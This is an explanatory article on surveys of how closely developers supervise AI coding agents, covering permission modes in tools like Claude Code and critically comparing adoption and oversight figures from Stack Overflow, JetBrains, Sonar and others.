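# Surveys of how closely developers and hobbyists supervise their AI agents

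## What supervising an AI agent means and how surveys ask about it

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. A chatbot can explain why a program crashes, but an agent can also open the program's files, change them, run the result and email someone about it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses much the same definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its products.

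A coding agent reads and changes a code base (the files that make up a piece of software) and runs commands on a computer. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. A personal agent, such as OpenClaw, is one that an individual keeps running on their own machine or server for their own purposes, perhaps to sort mail or send reminders. The large surveys mostly ask about work, so they barely cover personal agents. For *Agents on a leash* (2026), Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, included OpenClaw in a list of agent frameworks and asked who had used each of them for work.

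Supervision is what a person does to control an agent. Since 2025, several organisations have asked developers whether they use agents, how often they let agents run alone, and how much they trust the results. To interpret the answers, readers need some idea of what a person can do at each stage of an agent's work.

### One task and three points of control

A developer might find that her online shop shows the wrong delivery date for Sunday orders. She describes the problem to a coding agent. The agent searches the code base, opens the file that calculates dates, rewrites four lines and runs the test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the software still works correctly. One test fails. The agent edits the file again, reruns the tests, summarizes its changes and stops. The agent's work from start to stop is a turn. Her next request begins another turn, and the whole series of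 turns is a session.

She can approve actions beforehand. Depending on her settings, the agent stops before running the tests and shows a permission prompt, a request that the user allow one action. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the prompt for this step describes the action ("Run the test suite"), gives the command, and offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this command; yes, and switch to a more automatic mode; and no. She can also approve more than one action at a time by having the agent write out a plan and accepting it before any edit.

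She can watch the agent's steps on the screen as it works and interrupt to redirect it. This takes more attention than clicking yes, because nothing reminds her to look and she has to recognise a mistake while it is happening. Anthropic found in its records that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, but some did so for reasons that have little to do with control, such as the agent being slow or already having given them the help they needed.

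She can also review the result afterwards by reading the changed lines, trying the shop with a Sunday order, or asking a colleague to read the code before it goes live. Review works well for a file because she can restore the old version, but it comes too late for an email the agent has already sent. This is one reason the same habits may be safe with a coding agent and unsafe with a personal one.

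A developer can do any one of these activities without the others. One might approve forty prompts and never read the finished code. Another might turn the prompts off, leave, and check every changed line on returning. A third might work without prompts but watch the screen throughout, then accept the result without reviewing it. All three could truthfully say they supervise their agent. Anthropic's records show people moving between these styles. Experienced Claude Code users let more actions through without approval than newcomers do, and they also interrupt more often. Anthropic takes this as a change in how people oversee the agent and a sign that experienced users are still monitoring it. That is a reasonable reading, although an interruption proves only that somebody was watching at that moment.

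### Permission settings

Auto-approve covers any setting that lets the agent act without asking the user. The narrowest kind is an allow rule, which names a command that the agent may always run. When a developer answers "yes, and don't ask again" to a test command, Claude Code saves an allow rule in a settings file in the project, and the rule applies to later sessions in that project. Users can also write ask rules, which force a prompt, and deny rules, which block an action. Deny rules take precedence over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, even when the lower-priority rule is more specific.

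On top of the rules sits a mode, which sets the general level of prompting. Anthropic documents these main ones for Claude Code:

| Mode | What goes ahead without a prompt | What happens to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files and running read-only commands, such as listing a folder | The user approves or refuses most actions one by one |
| Accept edits | The same, plus edits to files in the project folder and simple commands that move or delete files there | The user approves or refuses most actions one by one |
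| Plan | Reading and exploring | The agent makes no edits until the user accepts its plan |
| Auto | Reading, and edits to files in the project folder | A second AI model allows or blocks the action |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | A few actions, such as deleting the user's home directory, still bring up a prompt |

Even Manual mode does not require the user to approve every action. Anthropic recommends accept-edits mode to people who would rather review changes afterwards than approve each one.

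Auto mode and bypass mode feel alike to the user because both rarely prompt for approval, but only auto mode checks the agent's actions. The second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage or changes to a live production system. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. It advises using bypass mode only in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where the agent cannot damage the user's own computer. Users of either mode would answer yes to a survey question about letting an agent "run without approval".

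Such settings exist outside Claude Code. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also combines lists of permitted commands with a classifier. It reports that its automatic review mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

The starting mode matters as much as the range of modes, since many people never change it. In February 2026 Anthropic described manual approval of each action as Claude Code's default. When the company launched auto mode, developers had to switch it on themselves, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By November 2026 Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for ordinary sessions in the terminal and VS Code. A developer who never changed the settings could therefore have answered "I approve each action" in February and "I don't" in November.

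Auto-approve also differs from an unattended run, in which the agent works while nobody watches or approves its actions. Turning prompts off makes a long unattended run possible because the agent no longer stops to wait for an answer. But a developer may still watch the screen with auto-approve on, and the settings don't record whether they do.

### What a survey figure consists of

Every survey percentage depends on the wording of the question, the answer options, the base (the people who answered the question, out of whom the percentage is calculated), and the sample (how those people came to take part). Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), for example, reports that 14% of developers used AI agents at work daily.

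Stack Overflow asked whether respondents were using AI agents in their work, "development or otherwise", and defined agents as autonomous software that can operate "with minimal to no direct human intervention". Because this definition includes an assumption about supervision, someone who approves every edit a coding agent makes could answer no in good faith.

The options were three kinds of yes (daily, weekly, monthly or less) and three kinds of no (planning to, using AI only for autocomplete-style help, and not planning to). The yes answers total 31%, so "14% use agents" and "31% use agents" can both come from the same answers.

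The base was the 31,877 people who answered this question, about 65% of everyone in the survey. Stack Overflow also published the daily figure for professional developers, 14.9%, and for professional developers who use AI, 17.5%. These figures and the overall one differ only because each is a percentage of a different group of respondents.

The sample was opt-in, meaning respondents chose to take part rather than being drawn at random from a known population. Our World in Data, a research publisher that reuses the figures, cautions that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, so the results may not represent developers worldwide.

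Weighting can correct part of such a skew by counting some respondents more than others, so that the sample matches known shares of the population. In *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the programming-tool maker JetBrains says it set quotas by region and then weighted by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products, so that its own customers would not dominate. Weighting works only on traits that the organisation measured and whose true shares it can estimate. If keen users of agents are more willing to answer a survey about them, weighting by region will leave most of that bias in place.

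Anthropic's study is based on usage logs, also called telemetry, which are the records a product keeps of what its users do. Logs don't rely on people's descriptions of their own behavior, but each company sees only its own products, and a log can show that no one approved an action without showing whether anyone was watching.

### Who uses the figures

Tool makers use these surveys to follow their market. JetBrains, for instance, compared how much code users of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave to agents. Employers use the surveys to set policy. Stack Overflow has turned its 2025 results into advice for companies, such as keeping humans in the loop, and invites them to contact its team about applying it. Neither company is neutral, but both publish enough of their wording for readers to check what respondents saw. Public bodies draw on the same data. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation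 of mostly rich countries, has a methodological note, *Stack Overflow Survey*, on its AI policy site.

Researchers also use the figures for a harder task, estimating how many agents run with nobody watching. They multiply the number of developers by the share who use agents, the share of those who leave an agent alone, and how often and for how long those developers do so. Surveys can supply the shares, but the durations have to come from logs. An error in any factor produces a proportional error in the estimate, so a loosely worded question about "autopilot" can distort the result.

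### When questions about agents appeared

Stack Overflow first asked about AI tools in 2023, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The AI section of its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) covered use, trust, accuracy and fears about jobs for "AI tools" in general, and had no question on agents. DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations deliver software, did not ask about agents that year either. Its *Survey Questions* (2024) covered how much people relied on AI for twelve tasks, from debugging to writing documentation, and where they encountered it. The item closest to agents was AI as an automated part of the tool chain.

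One exception was *State of AI Agents* (2024), for which LangChain, a maker of software for building agents, surveyed more than 1,300 professionals. It asked whether their companies had agents in production and what those agents were allowed to do. Most teams either limited their agents to reading or required human approval for more significant actions such as writing and deleting. The survey covered approval beforehand, but for systems that a company builds and operates, so it doesn't show how developers handle coding agents at their own desks.

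General surveys began to include questions about agents in 2025. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) announced 15 new questions on AI, some of them about agent tools. DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025) asked how often people had used "agent mode" in the previous three months, defining it as AI operating in the background, "possibly making changes without direct oversight". This question touches on autonomy, but because the definition says "possibly", a respondent whose agent works in the background but stops for approval before each change could give the same answer as one who lets everything through. DORA also asked how much effort people put into critically evaluating an AI's response for accuracy, which comes closer to review, but that question covered every kind of AI, not just agents.

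In April 2026, Stack Overflow then polled 1,100 developers and other professionals, asking directly, among other things, how often they leave agents on autopilot. Between May and July, JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers what percentage of their code agents had written the month before. That measures delegation, and a developer who delegates all their code may still inspect every line. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) came out on 6 October, after seven weeks of collecting answers, and its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports 30,903 responses. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow's general question also changed. Until 2025 it asked whether people used "AI tools" in their development process, and in 2026 it asked about "AI tools or AI agents" in their role at work.

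## Reading the figures on how many people use agents

Published estimates of the share of developers who use agents range from 31% to 90%, all from surveys run between 2025 and the summer of 2026. Part of that spread comes from developers taking up coding agents quickly during that period. The rest comes from what each organisation counted as an agent, how much use it required to count someone as a user, and whether it included people who use no AI when calculating the percentage.

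### The main figures side by side

The lowest figure comes from Stack Overflow (2025), whose agent question the previous section examined. Stack Overflow repeated the question in its April 2026 pulse survey but took a different approach in its annual survey later that year. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). The highest figure is in JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026).

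| Survey | Who the percentage is out of | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, annual, 2025 | 31,877 people who answered the question | "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?", with a definition | 31% yes, 14% daily |
| Sonar, October 2025 | 1,149 people who had used AI in their job in the past year | Whether they had started to use agents in development work | 64% yes |
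| Stack Overflow, pulse, late April 2026 | About 1,100 developers and other professionals | The 2025 question, with two of the "no" answers reworded | 59% yes, 37% daily |
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | More than 15,000 professional developers | Use of local or cloud coding agents at work | 90% at least weekly, 68% daily |
| Stack Overflow, annual, 2026 | Respondents who use AI tools | Which kinds of AI tool they use | 66% coding agents |

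For Sonar and JetBrains the table paraphrases, since neither company's write-up prints the question.

Sonar's 64% is about double the 31% that Stack Overflow reported a few months earlier, but Sonar's sample included only people who had used AI at work within the past year, according to its *State of Code report series*. Sonar also counted people who had only begun experimenting with agents. They make up 39 points of the 64%, and regular users make up the other 25, according to *The automation shift*, a post by Okuneva, one of Sonar's product marketers.

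The fairest comparison is with the professional developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey who use AI, of whom 37% used agents at all and 28% used them daily or weekly. The share who use agents "regularly" in Sonar's survey is only three points away from the share who use them at least weekly in Stack Overflow's. Nearly all the difference between the surveys comes from people who have tried an agent but don't use one regularly. Someone who had tried one twice would count among Sonar's experimenters, but could reasonably have answered either "monthly or infrequently" or "No, but I plan to" in Stack Overflow's survey.

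The 66% from 2026 also leaves out people who don't use AI. If 80% to 90% of respondents use it, then 53% to 59% of all respondents use coding agents. Stack Overflow also reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily, which on the same assumption is 39% to 43% of all respondents. These ranges are close to the pulse survey's 59% and 37%, so Stack Overflow's two 2026 surveys agree fairly well when both are measured as shares of all respondents.

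JetBrains' figures are much higher than Stack Overflow's. In Stack Overflow's pulse survey, 50% of respondents used agents at least weekly, and within about three months JetBrains reported 90%. JetBrains counted only people in coding roles, while Stack Overflow's respondents included students, academics and executives. That difference can't account for the gap, because full-stack developers alone reached only 51% in the pulse survey. Geography probably explains some of it. JetBrains set quotas by region and found that developers in China, Japan and South Korea were about twice as likely as Europeans to leave more than 80% of their code to agents.

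The wording may explain more. JetBrains counts agent use "in one form or another", and the products it lists include GitHub Copilot and its own AI features, which also do plain code completion. If it counted everyone who uses such a product as an agent user, the 90% includes some people who only accept completions. JetBrains has the better sample for describing programmers worldwide, so the true share using agents weekly in mid-2026 was probably well above the pulse survey's 50%. Weekly use can still be light, though. In the same JetBrains survey, a group of about 23% of developers wrote most of their code by hand and only about 10% of it with agents.

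### What counts as an agent

Stack Overflow's 2025 definition of agents as software that can operate "with minimal to no direct human intervention" is the most explicit of the five. Stack Overflow's chart of the pulse survey shows the question without a definition. Okuneva describes agents as able to do multi-step, goal-driven work, and JetBrains says only that agents can be local or in the cloud.

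DORA took a different approach in 2025. It first asked whether people used AI tools at work, then how often they used each of four modes: agent, chat, "collaborative" (using AI to make broad, coordinated code changes) and predictive text. Respondents only had to say how often they worked in each mode, not decide whether they were agent users.

Four borderline cases show how much the choice matters.

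| Case | Does the AI have tools to act with? | An agent under Stack Overflow's 2025 definition? | DORA's mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion, which suggests the next few lines as a developer types | No | No | Predictive text |
| A chatbot that searches the web before answering | Yes, but only for looking things up | Unclear | Chat |
| Copilot's agent mode, with the developer approving each edit | Yes | Strictly, no | Agent mode or collaborative |
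| A nightly script that sends error logs to a model and emails the model's summary to the team | No, because the script does the acting | Strictly, yes | Agent mode, arguably |

Stack Overflow's survey gives code completion its own answer, "No, I use AI exclusively in copilot/autocomplete mode". But the wording is ambiguous for developers who use Copilot's agent mode. "Copilot" is both a general word for an AI helper and the name of a GitHub product that now includes a coding agent. Someone who runs that agent all day could see the word and choose the answer meant for people who don't use agents.

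Stack Overflow's definition gets the last two rows backwards. The nightly script counts as an agent because it needs no human intervention, although its model can only return text. A coding agent whose user approves every edit doesn't count, although it can change files and run programs. The definition depends on how closely a person supervises the software and hardly at all on what the software can do. Anyone who applied it strictly would exclude the most careful supervisors from the count before asking about supervision.

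Respondents don't seem to have strictly applied the definition of an agent as software that needs next to no human intervention. In the pulse survey, where 59% said they used agents, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, which hardly fits that definition. In the 2025 survey, about 9,850 people (31%) said they used agents at work, but 12,301 answered the follow-up about which tasks they used agents for, and 12,823 rated the effect of agents on their work. At least 2,400 people therefore told Stack Overflow what they used agents for without having said they used them at work. Stack Overflow may have shown the follow-up to people who use AI only for completion, or respondents may have changed their minds about what counted as an agent. Either way, the 31% is only a rough measure of how many respondents use agents at work.

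Chatbots also make it harder to count agent users. When Stack Overflow gave agent users a list of ready-made tools in 2025, 82% ticked ChatGPT and 68% GitHub Copilot, against 41% for Claude Code. The list covered "agents, copilots or assistants", so it can't confirm who used an agent in the stricter sense. The answers don't prove that most "agent users" were only chatting either, since a person who works with a real coding agent may well use ChatGPT too.

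The word "agent" had a looser meaning by 2026. In that year's annual survey, Stack Overflow asked where people look for answers, and 70% chose "Ask an AI agent". In its summary, Stack Overflow describes these people as asking "their AI". Looking up an answer is what a chatbot does. Stack Overflow also labels the 66% inconsistently, as "coding agents" in one paragraph and "AI coding assistants/agents" in another. If respondents saw the longer label, the 66% includes people who use only code completion, and its resemblance to the pulse survey's 59% is partly coincidence.

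### Stack Overflow's jump from 31% to 59%

The 28-point rise between the 2025 survey and the pulse survey is the closest thing to a measured trend in agent use, because Stack Overflow kept the main question the same. A random sample of 1,100 people would have a margin of error of about three points either way, so chance alone can't explain the rise. But the pulse survey was not a random sample, and a change in who chose to respond could move the figure by more than three points.

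One result in Stack Overflow's chart seems to point to such a change. While agent use nearly doubled, the share of respondents who used no AI apparently rose from 14% to 21%. If both figures are right, the pulse survey drew a more divided group than the annual one, with more enthusiasts and more people who refuse AI.

A labelling mistake is more likely. In 2025 the last two answers were the "copilot/autocomplete" one, which 13.8% chose, and "No, and I don't plan to", which 37.9% chose. For the pulse survey, Stack Overflow replaced them with "No, and I use other AI-assisted technology that is not autonomous" and "No, and I also do not use other AI-assisted technologies". The chart shows 37% for 2025 beside the first new answer and 14% beside the second, which are almost exactly the percentages for the old answers. The 14% shown as using no AI in 2025 therefore appear to be the people who used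 it for autocomplete.

A better comparison uses another question from the same 2025 survey, in which Stack Overflow asked everyone whether they used AI tools in their development process. In response, 21.5% said no, including 5.3% who planned to start soon. In the pulse survey, 21% used no AI technology. Another 4% planned to use agents, and some of them may not have used other AI either. The share of people not using AI therefore seems to have stayed at a little over a fifth.

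The two samples look alike on that measure, which makes the growth in agent use more believable. It also suggests that the new agent users were already using AI tools, and that most people who didn't use AI still don't. The share of respondents who used AI tools but not agents fell from nearly half in 2025 to between 16% and 20% by April 2026.

The breakdown by job is less reliable. Stack Overflow attributes some of the growth to senior executives, half of whom reported daily use, and to software architects, at 52%. It also says that executive sponsorship is shaping what companies adopt. But the percentages for architects are exactly what 27 people would produce, and those for executives fit a group of about 28. In groups that small, a figure of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, not counting any bias from who volunteered. The 40% daily use among full-stack developers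 is more reliable because they are the largest group.

Stack Overflow also reports different figures for the same product from this one poll. Its write-up gives Claude Code's share of respondents as 51% in the text and 26% in a chart, and its October retrospective gives 55%, compared with 41% in 2025. The percentages may be based on different groups of respondents, but Stack Overflow doesn't say which, so the rise from 41% to 55% is hard to interpret.

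### How changing the question changed the trend

Stack Overflow's longest-running AI series covers tools in general. According to the company's retrospective, 44% of developers used them in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The 84% also cited for 2025 includes people who only planned to start using them. Two changes in wording break the continuity of the series.

The survey question changed in 2025. Our World in Data notes that respondents used to answer yes or no, but were now asked how often they used AI tools. Of the 79% counted as users in 2025, 13.7 points are people who chose "monthly or infrequently". People who use AI tools that rarely might well have answered no to the old question. Without them, the 2025 figure is about 65%, compared with 62% in 2024, so real growth between the two years could have been anywhere from about 3 to 17 points.

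The 2026 change was larger. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the question went from asking about AI tools in the "development process" to asking about AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work. Instead of choosing a frequency, respondents ticked the kinds of AI tool they use, such as coding assistants or chat tools, or ticked "I don't use AI tools". Our World in Data counts anyone who ticked at least one kind as a user.

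Both changes probably push the figure up. A programmer who uses a chatbot only to tidy her emails could truthfully answer no to the old question about her development process, but yes to the new one about her role at work. People who don't think of the suggestions in their code editor as "AI" may also recognise them when they see "coding assistants" on a list of tool types.

The third difference is who counts as a professional developer. Up to 2025 these were people who called themselves "a developer by profession". Stack Overflow dropped that question, so for 2026 Our World in Data uses respondents who said they create code as a primary part of their job. The new group includes scientists and analysts who program all day but don't think of themselves as developers. It may exclude some architects and team leads, and might even exclude a few developers who hand most of their coding to agents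 and no longer feel that they create the code, who are the most important people to include in a study of supervision.

Our World in Data publishes the four years as one series, with these notes attached. It calculates the shares from individual answers, so it can apply the same rule to all respondents within a year, but recalculation can't show how the 2026 respondents would have answered the 2025 question. To separate the effect of the wording from real change, Stack Overflow would have had to give the old question to a random half of its respondents. The problem is worse for the 31% and the 66%, because the wording, the answer format and the base all changed at once.

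Even within the 2026 survey, the number of people behind each figure varies a good deal. The survey had 30,903 respondents, but the three AI questions in the overview by Stack Overflow (2026) have between 13,900 and 14,450 answers each, less than half of the total. Stack Overflow also writes there that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Its announcement of the results appears to report the same hours, but for people who use AI daily, a smaller group.

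### How much of the code agents write

Asking developers what share of their code agents produce helps separate regular users from someone who tried an agent twice, who will give a low answer. JetBrains asked in its 2026 survey, "What percentage of the code that you produced last month for work was …?" Respondents gave separate percentages, which averaged 47% for code "fully generated by AI agents", 38% for code they wrote "with some AI assistance" and 27% for code they wrote entirely without AI.

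Those averages add up to 112%. JetBrains says this is because respondents chose from ranges and may not always have reported accurately. The options were 0%, 1–20%, 21–40%, 41–60%, 61–80%, 81–99%, 100% and "I don't know". To calculate the averages, JetBrains replaced each range with its midpoint, so "41–60%" became 50.5%.

Replacing each answer range with its midpoint can turn shares that add up to 100% into a total that doesn't. For example, a developer whose agent wrote 45% of her code, and who wrote another 45% with assistance and the last 10% by hand, would tick 41–60%, 41–60% and 1–20%. JetBrains would record these as 50.5, 50.5 and 10.5, for a total of 111.5%. A colleague with a split of 60, 30 and 10 would tick 41–60%, 21–40% and 1–20%, for a total of 91.5%. These errors go in both directions and should partly cancel.

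If a developer's true shares add up to 100% and she ticks the right ranges, the midpoints of those ranges can add up to at most 111.5%, or 101% if one of her three shares is zero. One developer in five told JetBrains that they write no code without AI, so the 101% limit applies to at least a fifth of the sample. If everyone answered accurately, the average total would be at most about 109%. The reported total is higher. Leaving aside the "I don't know" answers, whose treatment JetBrains doesn't describe, some respondents must have given shares that add up to more than 100%.

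JetBrains did filter out the most inconsistent answers, dropping respondents whose three ranges had lower ends totaling more than 150% or upper ends totaling less than 80%. In an accurate answer, the lower ends total at most 100% and the upper ends at least 100%, so this filter is lenient, especially on the high side. A developer who ticked 61–80% for agents, 61–80% for assisted code and 21–40% for code by hand has lower ends totaling 143%. JetBrains kept such answers and counted this one as 171.5%. The leniency is defensible because a stricter filter would have removed many people who had guessed only a little carelessly, but it leaves more room for overcounting than for undercounting.

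The excess is largest in the group where the categories are most likely to overlap. JetBrains sorted developers into three groups by their answers. The three averages total 105% for "agentic coders" (about 31% of the sample), 110% for "manual coders", and 120% for "AI-assisted coders", the largest group at 47%, whose averages are 40%, 60% and 20%. AI-assisted coders often let an agent write something and then rework it themselves. A respondent could easily count the same file as both "fully generated" and "written by you with some AI assistance".

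Scaling the three averages down so that they add up to 100 gives roughly 42% by agents, 34% with assistance and 24% by hand. This assumes that people overstated every category by the same proportion, and nobody knows whether they did. For most purposes it is enough to say that professional developers reported leaving somewhat over 40% of their code to agents in mid-2026. Answers varied widely, with about 22% of developers reporting that agents wrote more than 80% of their code. That share was 32% among people who mainly use Claude Code and 42% among those who mainly use Codex.

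The State of Web Dev AI survey, which 7,258 web developers answered in 2026, included a simpler version of the question, "What proportion of the code you produce is AI-generated?" In *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (2026), survey creator Sacha Greif reports an average of 54%, up from 28% in 2025. The survey's introduction, reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), gives 56%, a difference too small to matter much.

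The gap between either figure and JetBrains' 47% also matters little, because "AI-generated" is a wider category than "fully generated by AI agents". It includes functions copied from a chat window and accepted completions, neither of which involves an agent. Some of the code that JetBrains' respondents put under "with some AI assistance" would count as AI-generated here. The difference in wording alone should put the web developers' figure well above JetBrains', but it is only seven to nine points higher.

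Selection bias pushes the same way, because developers who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill out a survey about it, as the survey's introduction acknowledges. This makes the 54% less reliable as a description of web developers in general, but it affects the rise from 28% less, provided the survey drew similar respondents in both years. Respondents who use AI to produce nearly all their code were the second smallest group in 2025 and the largest in 2026. Greif also reports that 62.9% of respondents have used Claude Code, while JetBrains found that 39% of professional developers were using it at work. Greif's measure is much broader because it includes anyone who has ever used the tool.

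## Reading the answers on unattended runs

The share of code that agents write measures only delegation. Stack Overflow asked the most direct question about supervision in its late April 2026 pulse survey: "do you currently allow AI agents to complete tasks without your intervention?"

### Stack Overflow's five answers

Respondents chose one of five words, each explained in a sentence, although the question is worded like a yes-or-no one. The table paraphrases those explanations and gives the results from Stack Overflow's chart. Its last column assumes that only people who use agents answered, an assumption examined below.

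| Answer | What the respondent agrees to | Share of answers | Share of everyone surveyed, if only agent users answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Checks everything the agent produces before it changes or opens any file | 36% | 21% |
| Rarely | Checks most of the agent's work, and often stops it to look at a suggestion or task before it finishes | 24% | 14% |
| Sometimes | Leaves simple tasks to the agent, but often halts it on complex ones | 19% | 11% |
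| Often | Leaves simple and complex tasks to the agent, but watches closely and stops it now and then | 15% | 9% |
| Mostly | Leaves the agent to work for long periods, on simple and complex tasks, without intervening | 6% | 3.5% |

The explanations of the five answers describe different things, although the words themselves look like a single scale. "Never" and "Rarely" are mainly about checking work before it goes ahead. "Sometimes" depends on how hard the task is, "Often" on whether the developer is watching, and "Mostly" on how long the agent works. These factors vary independently among developers, so many of them will fit two answers or none.

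"Never" is the hardest answer to take literally. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read project files without a permission prompt, so even a developer who approves every edit and test run has let it open files before she checked anything. The agent has little to show her until it has read the code. "Never" was still the most popular answer, and many who chose it probably meant that they approve changes, or that they don't leave the agent alone.

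Some may have meant their answer literally. Someone who asks a chatbot for code, reads the reply and pastes it into a file by hand does check everything before any file changes. In the adoption figures, many people who say they use agents also list ChatGPT among their agent tools. The 36% could therefore include both careful users of coding agents and people who don't use a coding agent.

The experienced users in Anthropic's records, who approve fewer actions but interrupt more, are also hard to classify. Their approval habits fit "Often", but their frequent interruptions fit "Rarely" or "Sometimes". Two people who work the same way could easily give different answers.

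The explanations also don't cover review of finished work. The explanation for "Rarely" mentions review, but only of tasks the agent hasn't completed. Developers who leave an agent unattended for a long run would tick "Mostly" whether they read every changed line afterward or publish the code unread.

### How many of them leave agents unattended

Only some of these answers can describe unattended runs. "Often" doesn't, because respondents who chose it say they watch closely. "Mostly" comes closest, but someone who watches for an hour without stepping in could also choose it.

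The uncertain group is the 19% who answered "Sometimes". They let agents work on simple tasks autonomously, but it's unclear whether they stay at the screen. No answer fits a developer who makes coffee while an agent does a five-minute job. "Often" is wrong because she isn't watching, and "Mostly" is wrong because five minutes isn't a long period, so she probably chooses "Sometimes".

The share with unattended runs is about 6% if everyone in that group watches and 25% if no one does. The poll can't narrow this range, which itself assumes that people in the other groups answered as the explanations require.

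Respondents also judge for themselves what counts as "simple" or "complex". An engineer who has maintained a payment system for ten years may call a change to it simple when a newcomer wouldn't dare make it. Stack Overflow's 2026 annual survey used concrete tasks instead. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by a company that trains programmers, reports that 58% of respondents use AI to write or improve tests, while 46% neither use it for communication nor plan to. According to Stack Overflow, only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the ones that customers depend on. These answers show what the work was, though they don't measure supervision.

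### Where 63% and 60% come from

Stack Overflow gives two versions of its main result in the same post. Near the top, it says 63% of technologists "rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot". Further down, it says 60% of respondents block agents from making system changes they haven't approved. In the chart, "Never" and "Rarely" add up to 60%.

Stack Overflow doesn't explain the other three points. The post also gives the share of people with a single-agent setup as 68% in the text and 69% in a chart description, so its author may have worked from more than one version of the data. The 60% figure is the better one to use because readers can check it against the answers.

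The post's interpretation of the answers matters more than a three-point difference. "Block" fits the explanation of "Never" but not that of "Rarely", since people who check most of an agent's work let some of it through. Read literally, 36% block unapproved changes. The word "autopilot" isn't in the question. If "entirely on autopilot" means long periods without intervention, the 94% outside the "Mostly" group avoid it. The same chart could therefore support a headline of 36%, 60% or 94%, depending on which answers the writer counts as caution.

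The trade press reported the result even more vaguely. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, wrote for IT Brief that most organisations still limit the autonomy of agents. But Stack Overflow had asked individuals about their own workflows, so the 60% would include a developer who approves every edit out of habit at a company that doesn't require it. Another item in the poll suggests that employers aren't the main restraint. Only 28% agreed that policies from their IT or security teams were stopping them from using agents, while 63% disagreed. That item is about using agents at all, so it can't show how many companies require approvals, but it doesn't support a claim about most organisations.

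### Who answered

Stack Overflow doesn't say whether it asked all 1,100 respondents the question or only the 59% who use agents at work, though the results contain some clues.

It is hard to believe that everyone answered this question. The 41% who don't use agents would naturally have chosen "Never", since none of the five answers is "I don't use agents", but only 36% chose it. If everyone had answered, at least 5% of respondents would have to be people who don't use agents yet say that they sometimes or rarely let agents finish tasks alone. Even that minimum assumes that no agent user, however careful, chose "Never".

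A companion question in the same poll points the same way. Stack Overflow asked, again about current workflows, whether people coordinate or monitor more than one agent, and it split the answers by how often respondents use agents:

- 68% have a single agent, and 54% of them use agents daily
- 17% have several specialised agents, and 85% of them use agents daily
- 16% have several overlapping or coordinated agents, and 77% of them use agents daily

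Weighting each group's daily share in the companion question by the group's size gives about 63%. In the main adoption question, 37% of all respondents used agents daily and 59% used them at all, so about 63% of agent users used them daily. The weekly and monthly shares match just as closely, so the companion question must have been answered only by agent users. The question on intervention begins with the same words, so it probably went to the same people.

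On that assumption, 6% of agent users is about 3.5% of everyone surveyed (0.06 × 0.59), or roughly 39 people in a poll of 1,100. The 60% of agent users who answered "Never" or "Rarely" are 35% of everyone surveyed. Another 41% don't use agents and so can't leave one on autopilot. Together, these two groups make up about 76% of everyone surveyed, so the 63% is too low if read as describing technologists in general.

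The 6% is also a share of people, not of agent hours, so it doesn't measure how much agent work goes unwatched. People who leave agents alone for long periods probably run them for more hours than others do. Suppose 94 of 100 users each run an agent for one supervised hour a day, and the other six each run one for eight unattended hours. Those six would account for 48 of the 142 agent hours, or about a third. These numbers are invented, and real ones would have to come from session logs.

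### Asking about permissions instead

Notion, Amplify and Vercel's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* gives a figure four times as large. The three companies collected 1,053 responses between 16 May and 15 June 2026, only weeks after Stack Overflow's poll. Notion makes workplace software, Amplify Partners is a venture capital firm, and Vercel hosts websites and sells tools for building AI products, so all three have a commercial interest in agents.

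One survey question was, "What level of tool permissions do your agents have?" Among respondents who use agents, 10% chose read-only, 65% chose writing with a human in the loop, and 25% chose full autonomy. The share whose agents can write data rose to 90%, from 52% the year before.

The 25% describes what agents may do, whether or not anyone is watching them. On Stack Overflow's list, the answers "Often" and "Mostly" cover people who leave both simple and complex tasks to an agent. Together they make up 21%, close to the 25%. The two surveys look far apart only if the 25% is compared with the 6%. The match may be partly luck, given how different the respondents were. In the survey by Notion, Amplify and Vercel, 23% of respondents were founders or chief technology officers, and another 19% were AI engineers.

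"Your agents" is ambiguous as well. An engineer at a company that sells an AI support assistant could be thinking of that assistant, the coding agent on her laptop, or both. The assistant may have full autonomy to update a customer's address while the coding agent stops before every command, but she can give only one answer. The survey is about engineers who build AI products, and Notion, Amplify and Vercel describe the result as being about teams whose agents "write data", so many respondents probably had a product in mind. In that respect the survey resembles LangChain's 2024 survey more than Stack Overflow's poll.

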